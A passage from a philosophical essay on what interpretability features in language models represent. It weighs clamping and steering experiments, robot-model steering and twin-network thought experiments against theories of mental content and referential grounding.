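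Both scores start from the 20 tokens that the feature's direction most favours in the output. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are on this list. The output score measures how much strengthening the feature raises the probability of a token on the list when the prompt is only "In my experience,". The link to input tokens was strongest in the early layers and the link to output tokens in the late ones, as in Liu and Deng's results for Llama. Few features scored highly on both.

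One of their early features responds to the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of almost zero. Strengthening it moderately had no recognisable effect on a sentence that began "She saw a", and strengthening it a lot made the model write "school" over and over. A late feature for "hair" has an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81. When it was strengthened by a suitable amount, the model wrote a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

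These failures and successes help show what the features represent. "School" is what we would expect if the first feature represented that the word "primary" had just appeared, since "school" often comes next. The "hair" feature fits a label that names the words about to be written. So strengthening a feature can help us choose between the two token-level labels, even though both describe text.

Arad and colleagues got two to three times better results from steering when they discarded features with low output scores. So successful demonstrations use a selected group of features. Researchers show the bridge feature because it both responds to the bridge and makes the model write about it, and we can't assume that most features named after things in the world do both.

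However, a low score on both measures doesn't show that a feature has no effect. In the middle layers, where Templeton and colleagues found the bridge feature in Claude, most of the Gemma features scored low on both. Both scores are based on a fixed list of tokens, so they would miss features like those for California, whose effect depends on the question. This dependence also makes steering less predictable. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites earlier findings that the effect of steering varies with the prompt and can be the opposite of what was intended.

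### Whether clamping can choose between contents

There is a more basic objection to using any of these results to choose a label. Clamping changes a vehicle. What happens next depends on the model's weights, the text so far and the value c:

P(next token | text, fᵢ set to c)

This probability doesn't refer to the bridge, the topic or the strings. People who disagree about what the bridge feature represents can agree on the probability for every prompt and every c. So clamping seems able to show that the vehicle is real and has effects, as Egan would accept, but not what it represents.

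On this view, the three predictions seemed to test the contents only because we assumed that a clamped feature's effects would match its content. Someone who rejects that assumption can keep any label, whatever clamping produces. For example, the feature might represent the bridge itself, but clamping it might produce only a stream of bridge words because the later layers use it badly.

Clamping can also make a feature right or wrong, depending on what the feature represents. When a researcher turns on the bridge feature during a conversation about pretzels, the feature is in error if it represents that a bridge is present, that the input is about the bridge, or that the bridge's name has appeared. We can't tell from the experiment which of these errors it is. If the feature instead represents words the model is about to write, clamping makes it correct, because the model goes on to write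 them.

The best reply comes from theories on which a state's content depends on how a system uses it. According to the philosopher Ruth Millikan's theory, a state represents, roughly, whatever has to be the case for the parts of the system that use it to succeed in the normal way. A toad's brain state makes the toad snap, and snapping helps the toad only if food is there, so the state represents food. Shea's theory considers both how a state is used and what information it carries.

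If a theory like this is right, a vehicle's content depends partly on what the rest of the model does with it. The objection is then right that clamping acts on the vehicle, but wrong in what it concludes from this. The swap from Texas to California shows that later parts of the model use these features to work out which city to name. Labeling them as features that merely make the model output the word "California" would misdescribe that use.

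I think the reply is good but incomplete. These theories require both a use and a standard of success, and clamping reveals only the use. The same gap arose with Shea's test, which requires knowing whether the model's task is to predict text or to give true answers. The answer "Sacramento" could count as a success by either standard, and the clamping experiment would give the same result under both, as it would in two networks with different histories. Clamping can rule out labels that don't fit the feature's use, which is more than the objection allows, but the remaining labels may still differ on whether the feature represents something in the text or something in the world.

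### Values far outside the normal range

Theories that explain representation by use are about normal use, which doesn't include clamping a feature to 10 times its maximum activation. Templeton and colleagues found that they usually had to clamp features outside their natural range to get interesting results. At around 100 times the maximum, in either direction, the model tended to produce nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely.

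A simple calculation shows why large values swamp everything else. Most language models rescale an activation to a standard length before the next layer reads it. Suppose that the rest of an activation has length 10, that the bridge feature contributes a length of 3 at its maximum, and that the two are at right angles. After rescaling, the share of the standard length left for the rest is

10 / √(10² + (3k)²)

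where k is the multiple of the maximum.

| Multiple of the maximum (k) | Share left for the rest of the activation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 96% |
| 10 | 32% |
| 100 | 3% |

The lengths are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. At 10 times the maximum, the later layers still receive the user's request faintly, which may be why Golden Gate Claude could begin a pretzel recipe and then drift to the bridge. At 100 times, almost none of the request is left.

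Claude's claim to be the bridge is therefore weak evidence about what the feature normally represents. When someone asks Claude about the bridge, the feature fires within its usual range and Claude doesn't claim to be the bridge. It makes that claim only when the feature overwhelms whatever else Claude would use to answer a question about itself.

Templeton and colleagues suggest a less damaging reason for the large values. Related features normally fire together, and clamping raises only one of them, so the extra strength may make up for the absence of the others. If they are right, the effects may resemble normal ones. But then the network normally represents the bridge with a group of features, and a label that assigns the whole content to one of them overstates what that feature represents.

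The swaps in Claude 3.5 Haiku have the same problem to a smaller degree. Lindsey and colleagues applied features at 6 times their normal activation to make the model give a synonym instead of an opposite, though the answer changed at about 4 times in all three languages. Replacing Texas with a place that is not a US state sometimes required a stronger intervention than replacing it with another state. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the features for these other places fit less naturally into the steps the model was already carrying out.

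Switching a feature off avoids most of this difficulty, because zero is within every feature's normal range. Templeton and colleagues did this with a prompt about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The five features whose removal most reduced the model's preference for "Sacramento" over "Albany" included ones for Bryant, California, capitals and Los Angeles. The California feature was only the 97th most active on the prompt, so how strongly a feature fired was a poor guide to its importance. When they asked instead for the biggest rival of Bryant's team, removing the California feature made little difference.

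We would expect this pattern if the model uses the feature only for questions that depend on the state. Templeton and colleagues describe the example as somewhat cherry-picked, and on some other prompts the important features mostly concerned the input or the output. The example is still better evidence of ordinary use than Golden Gate Claude's replies. A comparable test for the bridge feature would be to switch it off while Claude gives directions from San Francisco to Sausalito, and check whether the route gets worse or only the wording changes.

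### Movement instead of words

All of these effects appear in text, so they could be described as merely effects on words. That is harder to argue for models that control robots. A vision-language-action model takes in camera images, a written instruction and often the positions of the robot's joints, and it produces movements. Developers usually make one by training an existing model of text and images to imitate recorded demonstrations.

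Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, looked for neurons in two such models whose output directions favoured words like "slow" or "up". They then held a whole group S of these neurons at a fixed value α:

fᵢ = α if neuron i is in S, and its usual value otherwise

In simulation, clamping the groups of neurons for "fast" moved the end of the arm 28 percent further on average than clamping the groups for "slow". When a real arm lifted a toy penguin into a basket, clamping "low" neurons gave the lowest paths. In a second task, with a toy seal, clamping "slow" neurons gave the smallest planned movements, though the arm carried out only the unsteered plan. Clamping "high" and "fast" neurons made little difference, possibly because the model's usual movements were already high and fast. Clamping random neurons also had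 little effect, and adding the word "low" or "slow" to the instruction had less effect than clamping.

The trained model outputs only codes for movements, so a label that names the words about to be written fits poorly here. But Häon and colleagues chose the neurons by the words they are most strongly linked to, so whatever links them to the word "slow" also links them to slow movement. A defender of near contents can still say that the neurons represent the next movement codes. This is like saying that a toad's brain state represents its tongue muscles, and it has the same weakness, because the right codes for a slow movement can vary with position.

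Speed and height are also properties of the robot's own behaviour, so *slow* may work more like an instruction than a description of something the robot has detected. We can therefore learn little from these results about how features represent objects. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) is more relevant to that question. Its features can each have three numbers instead of one, which suits things like positions in space. Two objects lay at opposite ends of a table, and the instruction named one of them. Without changing the images or the instruction, the researchers looked for the smallest set of features that would redirect the planned reach to the other object. They then tried the same sets on new scenes and compared the effect with that of replacing the whole activation.

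| Where they changed features | Average number of features | Share of the full effect |
|---|---|---|
| The noun in the instruction | 2.15 | 83.8% |
| Part of the camera image | 20.4 | 84.6% |
| The token from which the model reads off its action | 1.0 | 99.7% |

Ordinary autoencoder features also worked, though they needed larger sets at the first two points. Steering robots is sometimes less reliable. *DiMaS* (2026) found that simple methods, which add a fixed direction, gave inconsistent results. Its own method changed the movement speed of two models mostly without harming their performance, but changing the height of one model's movements made it fail more often.

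The features in the first row of the table could still represent words, since changing them at the noun may amount to swapping one noun for another. The last row is more relevant to the question of distance. A single feature near the output redirects the reach to a place on the tabletop, and reaching there is useful only if the object is there. On a theory that appeals to use, this supports the view that the feature represents the object's location rather than the pattern of pixels, provided that training favoured reaches that arrived at their objects. Success is also easier to define here than for text, because an arm that misses the object has plainly failed.

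But the feature might encode where the object appears in the camera image instead of where it is on the table. Moving the camera would help distinguish these possibilities. If setting the feature to the same value still sent the arm to the same place on the table, even though that place now appeared elsewhere in the image, the feature would be tracking a location in the room. If the arm missed by as much as the image had shifted, it would be enough to describe the feature as encoding a position in the image.

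## What training history and links to the world could settle

Moving a robot's camera would help show what a feature in the robot's network tracks now. On many theories of content, what the feature represents also depends on how it arose, which no test on a finished network measures.

### Two networks with the same weights

Suppose that developers on Earth train network A on a large body of text, some of it about the Golden Gate Bridge. On a planet with no such bridge, novelists write about an invented world, and by an enormous coincidence their text matches A's letter for letter. Developers there train network B on it. Training is a fixed procedure,

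w = Train(w₀, D, s)

where w₀ stands for the starting weights, D for the training data and s for the random choices along the way, such as the order of the passages. If all three match, A and B end up with the same weights. To cover models that also take images, we can add artists whose pictures happen to match A's photographs pixel for pixel.

The bridge features in A and B then have the same activation as each other on every sentence and picture, so a test of cross-modal invariance can't tell them apart. Clamping can't either, since the probability of each next token depends only on the weights, the text so far and the clamped value. But A's training text originally came from people who saw and crossed a bridge, while B's came from people who made one up. If a feature's history helps determine what it represents, only A's feature could represent the Golden Gate Bridge.

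Philosophers have described several such cases. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, imagine a community that speaks English*, a language with the syntax of English but very different meanings. A model trained on its text would plausibly learn the same weights as one trained on English. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an untrained model whose random starting weights happen to equal those of a trained one. They conclude that its states represent nothing, because no training gave them a function. In another of their cases, a model that has only been pre-trained happens to have the same weights as one that was also trained on human preferences. The first model would lack whatever content the preference training gave the second.

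The original case is Donald Davidson's Swampman, an exact copy of a person that lightning creates by accident in a swamp. According to Landau and Keren, Shea accepts that Swampman's states would have no settled content at first, but thinks they could acquire it as he learned from feedback. A language model's weights usually stay fixed while people use it, so an accidental copy of A would presumably need further training before its states could acquire content this way.

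None of this shows that A's feature represents the bridge. Someone who thinks that training gave the feature only the function of predicting text will say that both features represent the same strings, whatever their histories. The two networks show only that, if history matters, we need to know a feature's history as well as its cross-modal responses and the effects of clamping it to establish that it represents something in the world.

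### Denying that history matters

One reply is that A and B behave identically. No user could notice if they were swapped, so it is hard to see what a difference in content would explain. This reply fits semantic internalism, which Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe as the view that a word's meaning depends on facts inside the thinker, such as a concept's role in reasoning. On this view, the bridge features would have the same content in A and B because they play the same role in both.

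This avoids relying on training history but doesn't support a label that names a thing in the world. Nothing connects B with the Golden Gate Bridge, so the content both networks share can't include the bridge itself. It would have to be more like a description, such as *a long orange suspension bridge at the mouth of a bay*, which fits the novelists' bridge equally well.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also doubt that roles alone determine meaning. Even the word "and", which seems the best case for internalism, has a role that other things share. The rule that "A and B" is true only when both parts are true has the same form as the rule for an electrical circuit that turns on only when both inputs are on. A pattern of roles therefore fits many subjects unless something else determines what the parts stand for.

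Another option is to ignore a network's past and look at its present surroundings. Suppose B ends up on Earth, running a travel website in San Francisco. Visitors who have just seen the bridge write to B, its feature fires, and its directions get them to Sausalito. B's links to the bridge are now the same as A's, so a theory based only on current causes and uses could imply that B's feature represents the bridge.

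This is a better defence of the worldly label, but it makes content depend on where a network runs and who writes to it, which neither experiment measures. The defence also needs a standard of success. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that, without a history of selection, there is no objective basis for counting some outputs as correct and others as incorrect. A critic could reply that directions fail when they get the travellers lost, but that standard comes from the travellers' purposes, which brings the view closer to Egan's.

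### The function of carrying information

Coelho Mollo and Millière use the term referential grounding for the connection between a representation and the thing in the world that it is about. They distinguish it from other things people call grounding, such as the links between words or between words and sensory states. In the version of their paper that appeared in February 2026, Coelho Mollo and Millière give two conditions for it:

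- **Causal-informational relation:** the internal state carries information about the thing, perhaps through a long and indirect chain.
- **Selection history:** evolution, learning or training gave the state the function of carrying that information.

They think language models meet the first condition fairly easily. A model's training text comes from people who interact with the world, so the model is one more link in a chain of testimony, like the texts that connect us with Aristotle.

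The second condition is harder to meet, because the immediate function of a language model is to predict the next token. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that training can also give its states further functions, which the model fulfils by predicting tokens. Their clearest example is the training on human preferences that developers of chat models carry out after pre-training. Suppose judges see two answers to a question about the bridge and prefer the true one, y₊, to the false one, y₋. One common method, Direct Preference Optimization, then reduces the loss

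L = −log σ( β · [ log( p(y₊) / p₀(y₊) ) − log( p(y₋) / p₀(y₋) ) ] )

Here p is the probability the model now gives to an answer, p₀ is the probability it gave before this stage, σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a positive constant. The loss falls as the true answer becomes more probable relative to the false one. If a feature helps the model give true answers because it carries information about the bridge, this training favours the feature because it carries that information.

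But the formula contains the judges' choice, not the fact about the bridge. If the judges shared a false belief, training would reward the false answer. Coelho Mollo and Millière's example avoids this problem by assuming that the judges rank answers only by how true they are, but real judges are less reliable. Stone and Stojnić's *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) cites evidence that non-expert raters often prefer an answer that convincingly supports a user's mistake. Judges who can check an answer will still often prefer it because it is true, so truth can help explain what training favoured.

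Applying the argument to a particular feature is harder. Claude's bridge feature may have formed in pre-training and survived the later stage only because nothing changed it. To meet the second condition, it must have survived at least partly because it helped Claude give true answers. Researchers could look for evidence by training copies of one pre-trained model, some with judges who reward true claims about the bridge and others with judges who reward false ones, and comparing what happens to the feature.

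Grindrod (2024), whom Coelho Mollo and Millière quote, thinks it would be odd if such a "relatively marginal procedure" made the difference between representing the world and not representing it. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that the procedure doesn't have to explain why models are impressive, only to supply a standard of success that involves the world. If they are right, the bridge feature could keep the same direction, triggers and effects through this stage and still come to represent something new. That is strange, but no stranger than saying that A and B differ in content.

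Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that pre-training can sometimes be enough. Suppose a body of text states 1,000 facts about landmarks, each in 10,000 different wordings. A network that memorised the text would have to store ten million sentences, whereas one that kept track of the facts and learned general ways of phrasing them could store far less. This pushes training towards states that track what the sentences describe. They expect pre-training to be enough in limited domains with strict rules, such as Othello. Nanda and colleagues found that an Othello model's activations mark each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move.

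However, network B uses the same states to store its text just as efficiently, even though that text does not derive from any landmarks. Efficiency can therefore explain why such states form, but on a historical theory, what they are about still depends on where the text came from.

The two conditions also affect how much cross-modal responses matter. Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that CLIP meets the second condition, because its training rewards only matching pictures with captions. When developers attach an image encoder to a finished language model without training the language model further, the language model keeps whatever grounding it had but gains none. This was the setup in the GPT-J experiment, so on this view the neurons that responded to horses did not come to represent horses by receiving pictures of them. A robot's body can add grounding if training favours internal states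 because they help the robot succeed, but not if the language model only passes instructions to a separate controller.

In a 2026 post about the paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière add that a model's contents might be partly "alien", with categories that people don't use. A feature could then represent something outside the text other than what its label names. Part of the bridge feature's weak activity might reflect such a category rather than error or noise.

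### Structural correspondence

Williams considers another possible link to the world, in which a set of internal states matches a set of things in its pattern of relations. If m assigns a thing to each internal state, the match requires that

R(a, b) holds exactly when S(m(a), m(b)) holds

where R is a relation between states and S is a relation between things. The standard example is the place cells in a rat's brain. Cells for neighbouring places have strong connections to each other, and some models of navigation suggest that rats use these connections to plan short routes.

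Structural matches between a system's internal states and the world are too common to establish representation by themselves. Slight differences in colour between neurons might match some pattern in the surroundings, but nothing in the brain responds to those colours. Distances between activity patterns in a frog's brain might, by chance, match the distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but the match wouldn't help the frog. Williams therefore also requires that later processing respond to the relation between the internal states (causal sensitivity) and that the system's success depend on how good the match is (success relevance).

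For the first condition, Williams cites an experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick on how language models name capital cities. In certain layers, the model added a vector to its activation, which changed the likely answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When the researchers added the same vector during a question about China, the answer became "Beijing". The vector had no effect in 37 percent of cases, so it is only part of the mechanism. But the results suggest that, unlike the colour of a neuron, the offset between a country and its capital can affect a model's processing.

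The second condition depends on what counts as success. Williams, like Shea, decides this by asking what training stabilised. By that test, success in pre-training is producing probable text, and success in training on human feedback can be, as we saw, giving accurate answers. Neither standard settles which match the model uses. To predict what somebody with poor geography would write, a pre-trained model might first represent the real capitals and then depart from them, or it might use only patterns in how people mention countries and cities together.

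These possibilities have different implications where common usage differs from fact. "Australia" may appear more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", for example. Williams proposes adjusting a model's activations to match either the real capitals or the usage patterns more closely, then checking which change improves its performance more. Chen and colleagues did something similar in 2023. They moved the activations for city names away from the values that fitted the cities' true coordinates, and two models became much worse at identifying each city's country. Moving the activations closer to those values helped slightly.

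Williams finds this suggestive but incomplete. The models had only been through pre-training, so Chen and colleagues should have measured success by the answers' probability rather than their truth. They also didn't test the rival explanation by making the activations fit patterns of usage. Williams concludes that structural correspondence could give a text-only model content about the world, but that we don't yet know whether it does.

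On this approach, we would have to study the bridge feature together with features for other landmarks. Their arrangement might match the map of San Francisco or how often people mention the landmarks together. The bridge feature's closest neighbours include features for *Vertigo* and a basketball team, which looks more like the second, although we would still need to know which relations Claude uses. Clamping one feature tests only whether Claude is sensitive to that feature, so researchers would have to change the relations between several features to test the correspondence.

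An account based on structure also needs history. A and B have the same activations, so B's activations match the map of San Francisco as well as A's do. If only A represents the city, it must be because the match helped A do what its training selected for.

### Profiles of reference

Perhaps no single fact connects a feature with the bridge. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, argues that reference is a profile with many parts rather than a single link from a word to an object. The parts include descriptions, memories, perceptions, inferences, feelings, social uses and ways of correcting mistakes. We judge that other people are talking about Paris without inspecting a link in their heads, because they can answer questions about it, accept corrections and distinguish it from Paris, Texas.

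Language models lack some of these strands, such as perception and memories of their own experiences, but according to Rhee they can still refer to things in a derivative way. People's dealings with the world leave patterns in language, and training turns those patterns into stable numerical relations that affect what the model does. On this view, features for particular things are indirect evidence of such a profile. The bridge feature would contribute to the profile without having to represent the bridge on its own.

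This fits the evidence that Claude uses groups of related features, but it makes it harder to tell how far out the content lies. A model can also describe Sherlock Holmes, distinguish him from other detectives and accept corrections about him, so a rich profile doesn't show that the thing exists. B also has the same numerical relations as A. Rhee traces grounding back to human dealings with the world, so the source of their text is again what distinguishes the two networks.

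Quigley and Maynard (2026), in *A Framework for Auditing Grounding Claims*, also replace a single verdict with a profile, but theirs consists of separate tests. These tests include whether a system interprets single symbols correctly, whether it can combine them, and how well its interpretations withstand disturbance. In a small simulated world, their agent interpreted individual symbols accurately but failed on a combination they had held back.

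Quigley and Maynard's framework distinguishes whether a mechanism contributes to success now from whether training retained it because of that contribution. By switching mechanisms off, they found evidence that mechanisms contribute now, both in this agent and in a set of word vectors. They did not establish in either case why training had retained them. Clamping the bridge feature doesn't show why training retained that feature either. Their framework also counts an interpretation supplied by the researcher as part of the measuring instrument, which is a fair description of a label that somebody attaches to an autoencoder feature.

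### Words and their users

Philosophers have said more about the words that models produce than about individual features. As Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe their view, Mandelkern and Linzen argue that words can inherit their reference from the people who used them before. Suppose Lucy, who had never heard of Peano, reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Gödel proved it, so her only belief about Peano is false. When she repeats the claim, she is still talking about Peano, because she got the name from people who use it for him. Mandelkern and Linzen think a language model can get names from its training text in the same way. On this view, "Golden Gate Bridge" refers to the bridge in A's output but not in B's.

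Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that borrowing a name requires an intention. Saul Kripke, who helped to develop this account of names, gave the example of somebody who hears "Napoleon" and decides to give the name to a pet aardvark. The name then no longer refers to the emperor, because the speaker doesn't intend to keep its reference. Their own argument for the conclusion that model outputs are meaningless has two premises:

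- **Meaning needs intentions:** the same marks can mean different things, and the speaker's intention decides between them. For instance, "bat" can mean an animal or a piece of sports equipment, and a "boot" is footwear in Canada but can be part of a car in Britain.
- **Models lack the right intentions:** they learn to predict tokens, and tokens often don't correspond to meaningful units. The text "bat" also gets the same code whichever kind of bat it is about.

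A speaker has the required intention if a concept of the animal leads them to say "bat", even without a conscious plan. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that without such concepts, a model's output is like a trail that an ant happens to leave in the shape of a sentence. Readers can learn from the output only by treating it as though somebody had meant it.

Stone and Stojnić reject the first premise. In their example, a doctor's watch has stopped, and a patient has changed rooms without the doctor knowing. The doctor points to the patient's old room and says, "She should receive her medication in two hours." The nurse gives the medicine to the wrong patient at the wrong time, but can fairly claim to have followed the instruction. The sentence therefore meant something other than what the doctor had in mind. Stone and Stojnić think that social conventions and the ordinary mechanisms of language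 production can give words their meanings without an intention behind each use. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that the doctor at least intended to speak English and to refer to somebody, and that a chatbot has neither intention.

### From words to internal features

The idea that names inherit their reference from earlier users is hard to apply to features. Nobody used the bridge feature's direction to refer to anything before training produced it. The feature could inherit the reference of the words that activate it, but it also responds to photographs, which have no such history of use. If a feature fired on the title of a book about the bridge, we would still have to decide whether it inherited a reference to the book or to the bridge.

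A related proposal by Cappelen and Dever, which Hattiangadi and Schoubye also discuss, suits features better. Cappelen and Dever compare a name to a file of information, and the file is about whatever was the dominant source of that information. If the bridge feature works like a file, its dominant source is plausibly the bridge. This would explain how Claude could have false information about the bridge. B's file would have no bridge as its source. But writers and their sentences are also sources of the information, so the distality problem remains, because we still have to explain why the bridge is the dominant source.

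The first premise of the meaninglessness argument doesn't apply to features. Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain intentions in terms of concepts, so concepts can't get their content from intentions without starting a regress. If features have content, they presumably have it the way concepts do. Their support for the second premise is more relevant, since it concerns what happens inside a model. But the point about "bat" applies mainly to the code that enters the first layer. Later layers use the context, as Claude's feature for functions that add showed.

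Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that implicit beliefs involve internal units that correspond to parts of the world and whose properties vary systematically with the properties of those parts. Features could fit this description, but whether they do is much the same question that Williams leaves open.

The dispute over whether a model's words refer may therefore not settle what its features represent. Stone and Stojnić separate questions about a system's language from questions about the system itself, so the word "bridge" in Claude's answer could refer to the bridge even if the feature that helped produce it represents only a topic. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue from internal states that represent the world to outputs that refer to it, so on their approach we have to settle the content of the features first.

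| Theory | Fact that it needs | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Dretske's many routes | Each kind of input is a sign of the bridge, and learning recruited it as one | Cross-modal response, but only on the variety of routes |
| Lloyd's rule | Which single event is most probable when the feature fires | Cross-modal response |
| Millikan's theory of use | What has to be so for later layers to succeed in the normal way | Clamping, but only on the use |
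| Shea's task functions | What training stabilised, and which correlation explains the system's success | Clamping, but only on the use |
| Coelho Mollo and Millière on referential grounding | The feature carries information about the bridge, and training gave it that function | Neither on the function |
| Structural correspondence, as Williams describes it | Success depends on a match between relations among features and relations among things | Clamping, if it changes the relations between features |
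| Semantic internalism | The feature's role inside the network | Both, but the content is not the bridge itself |
| Rhee on referential profiles | Stable relations in the model that come from people's dealings with the bridge | Both on the relations, neither on where they come from |
| Mandelkern and Linzen on inherited reference | How people used the word before the model did | Neither |
| Cappelen and Dever on dominant sources | What most of the information in the training data came from | Neither |
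| Hattiangadi and Schoubye on intentions | Concepts that lead the model to use its words | Both, if features can be concepts |
| Egan's deflationary view | What the theorist wants to explain | Both, as limits on the choice of label |
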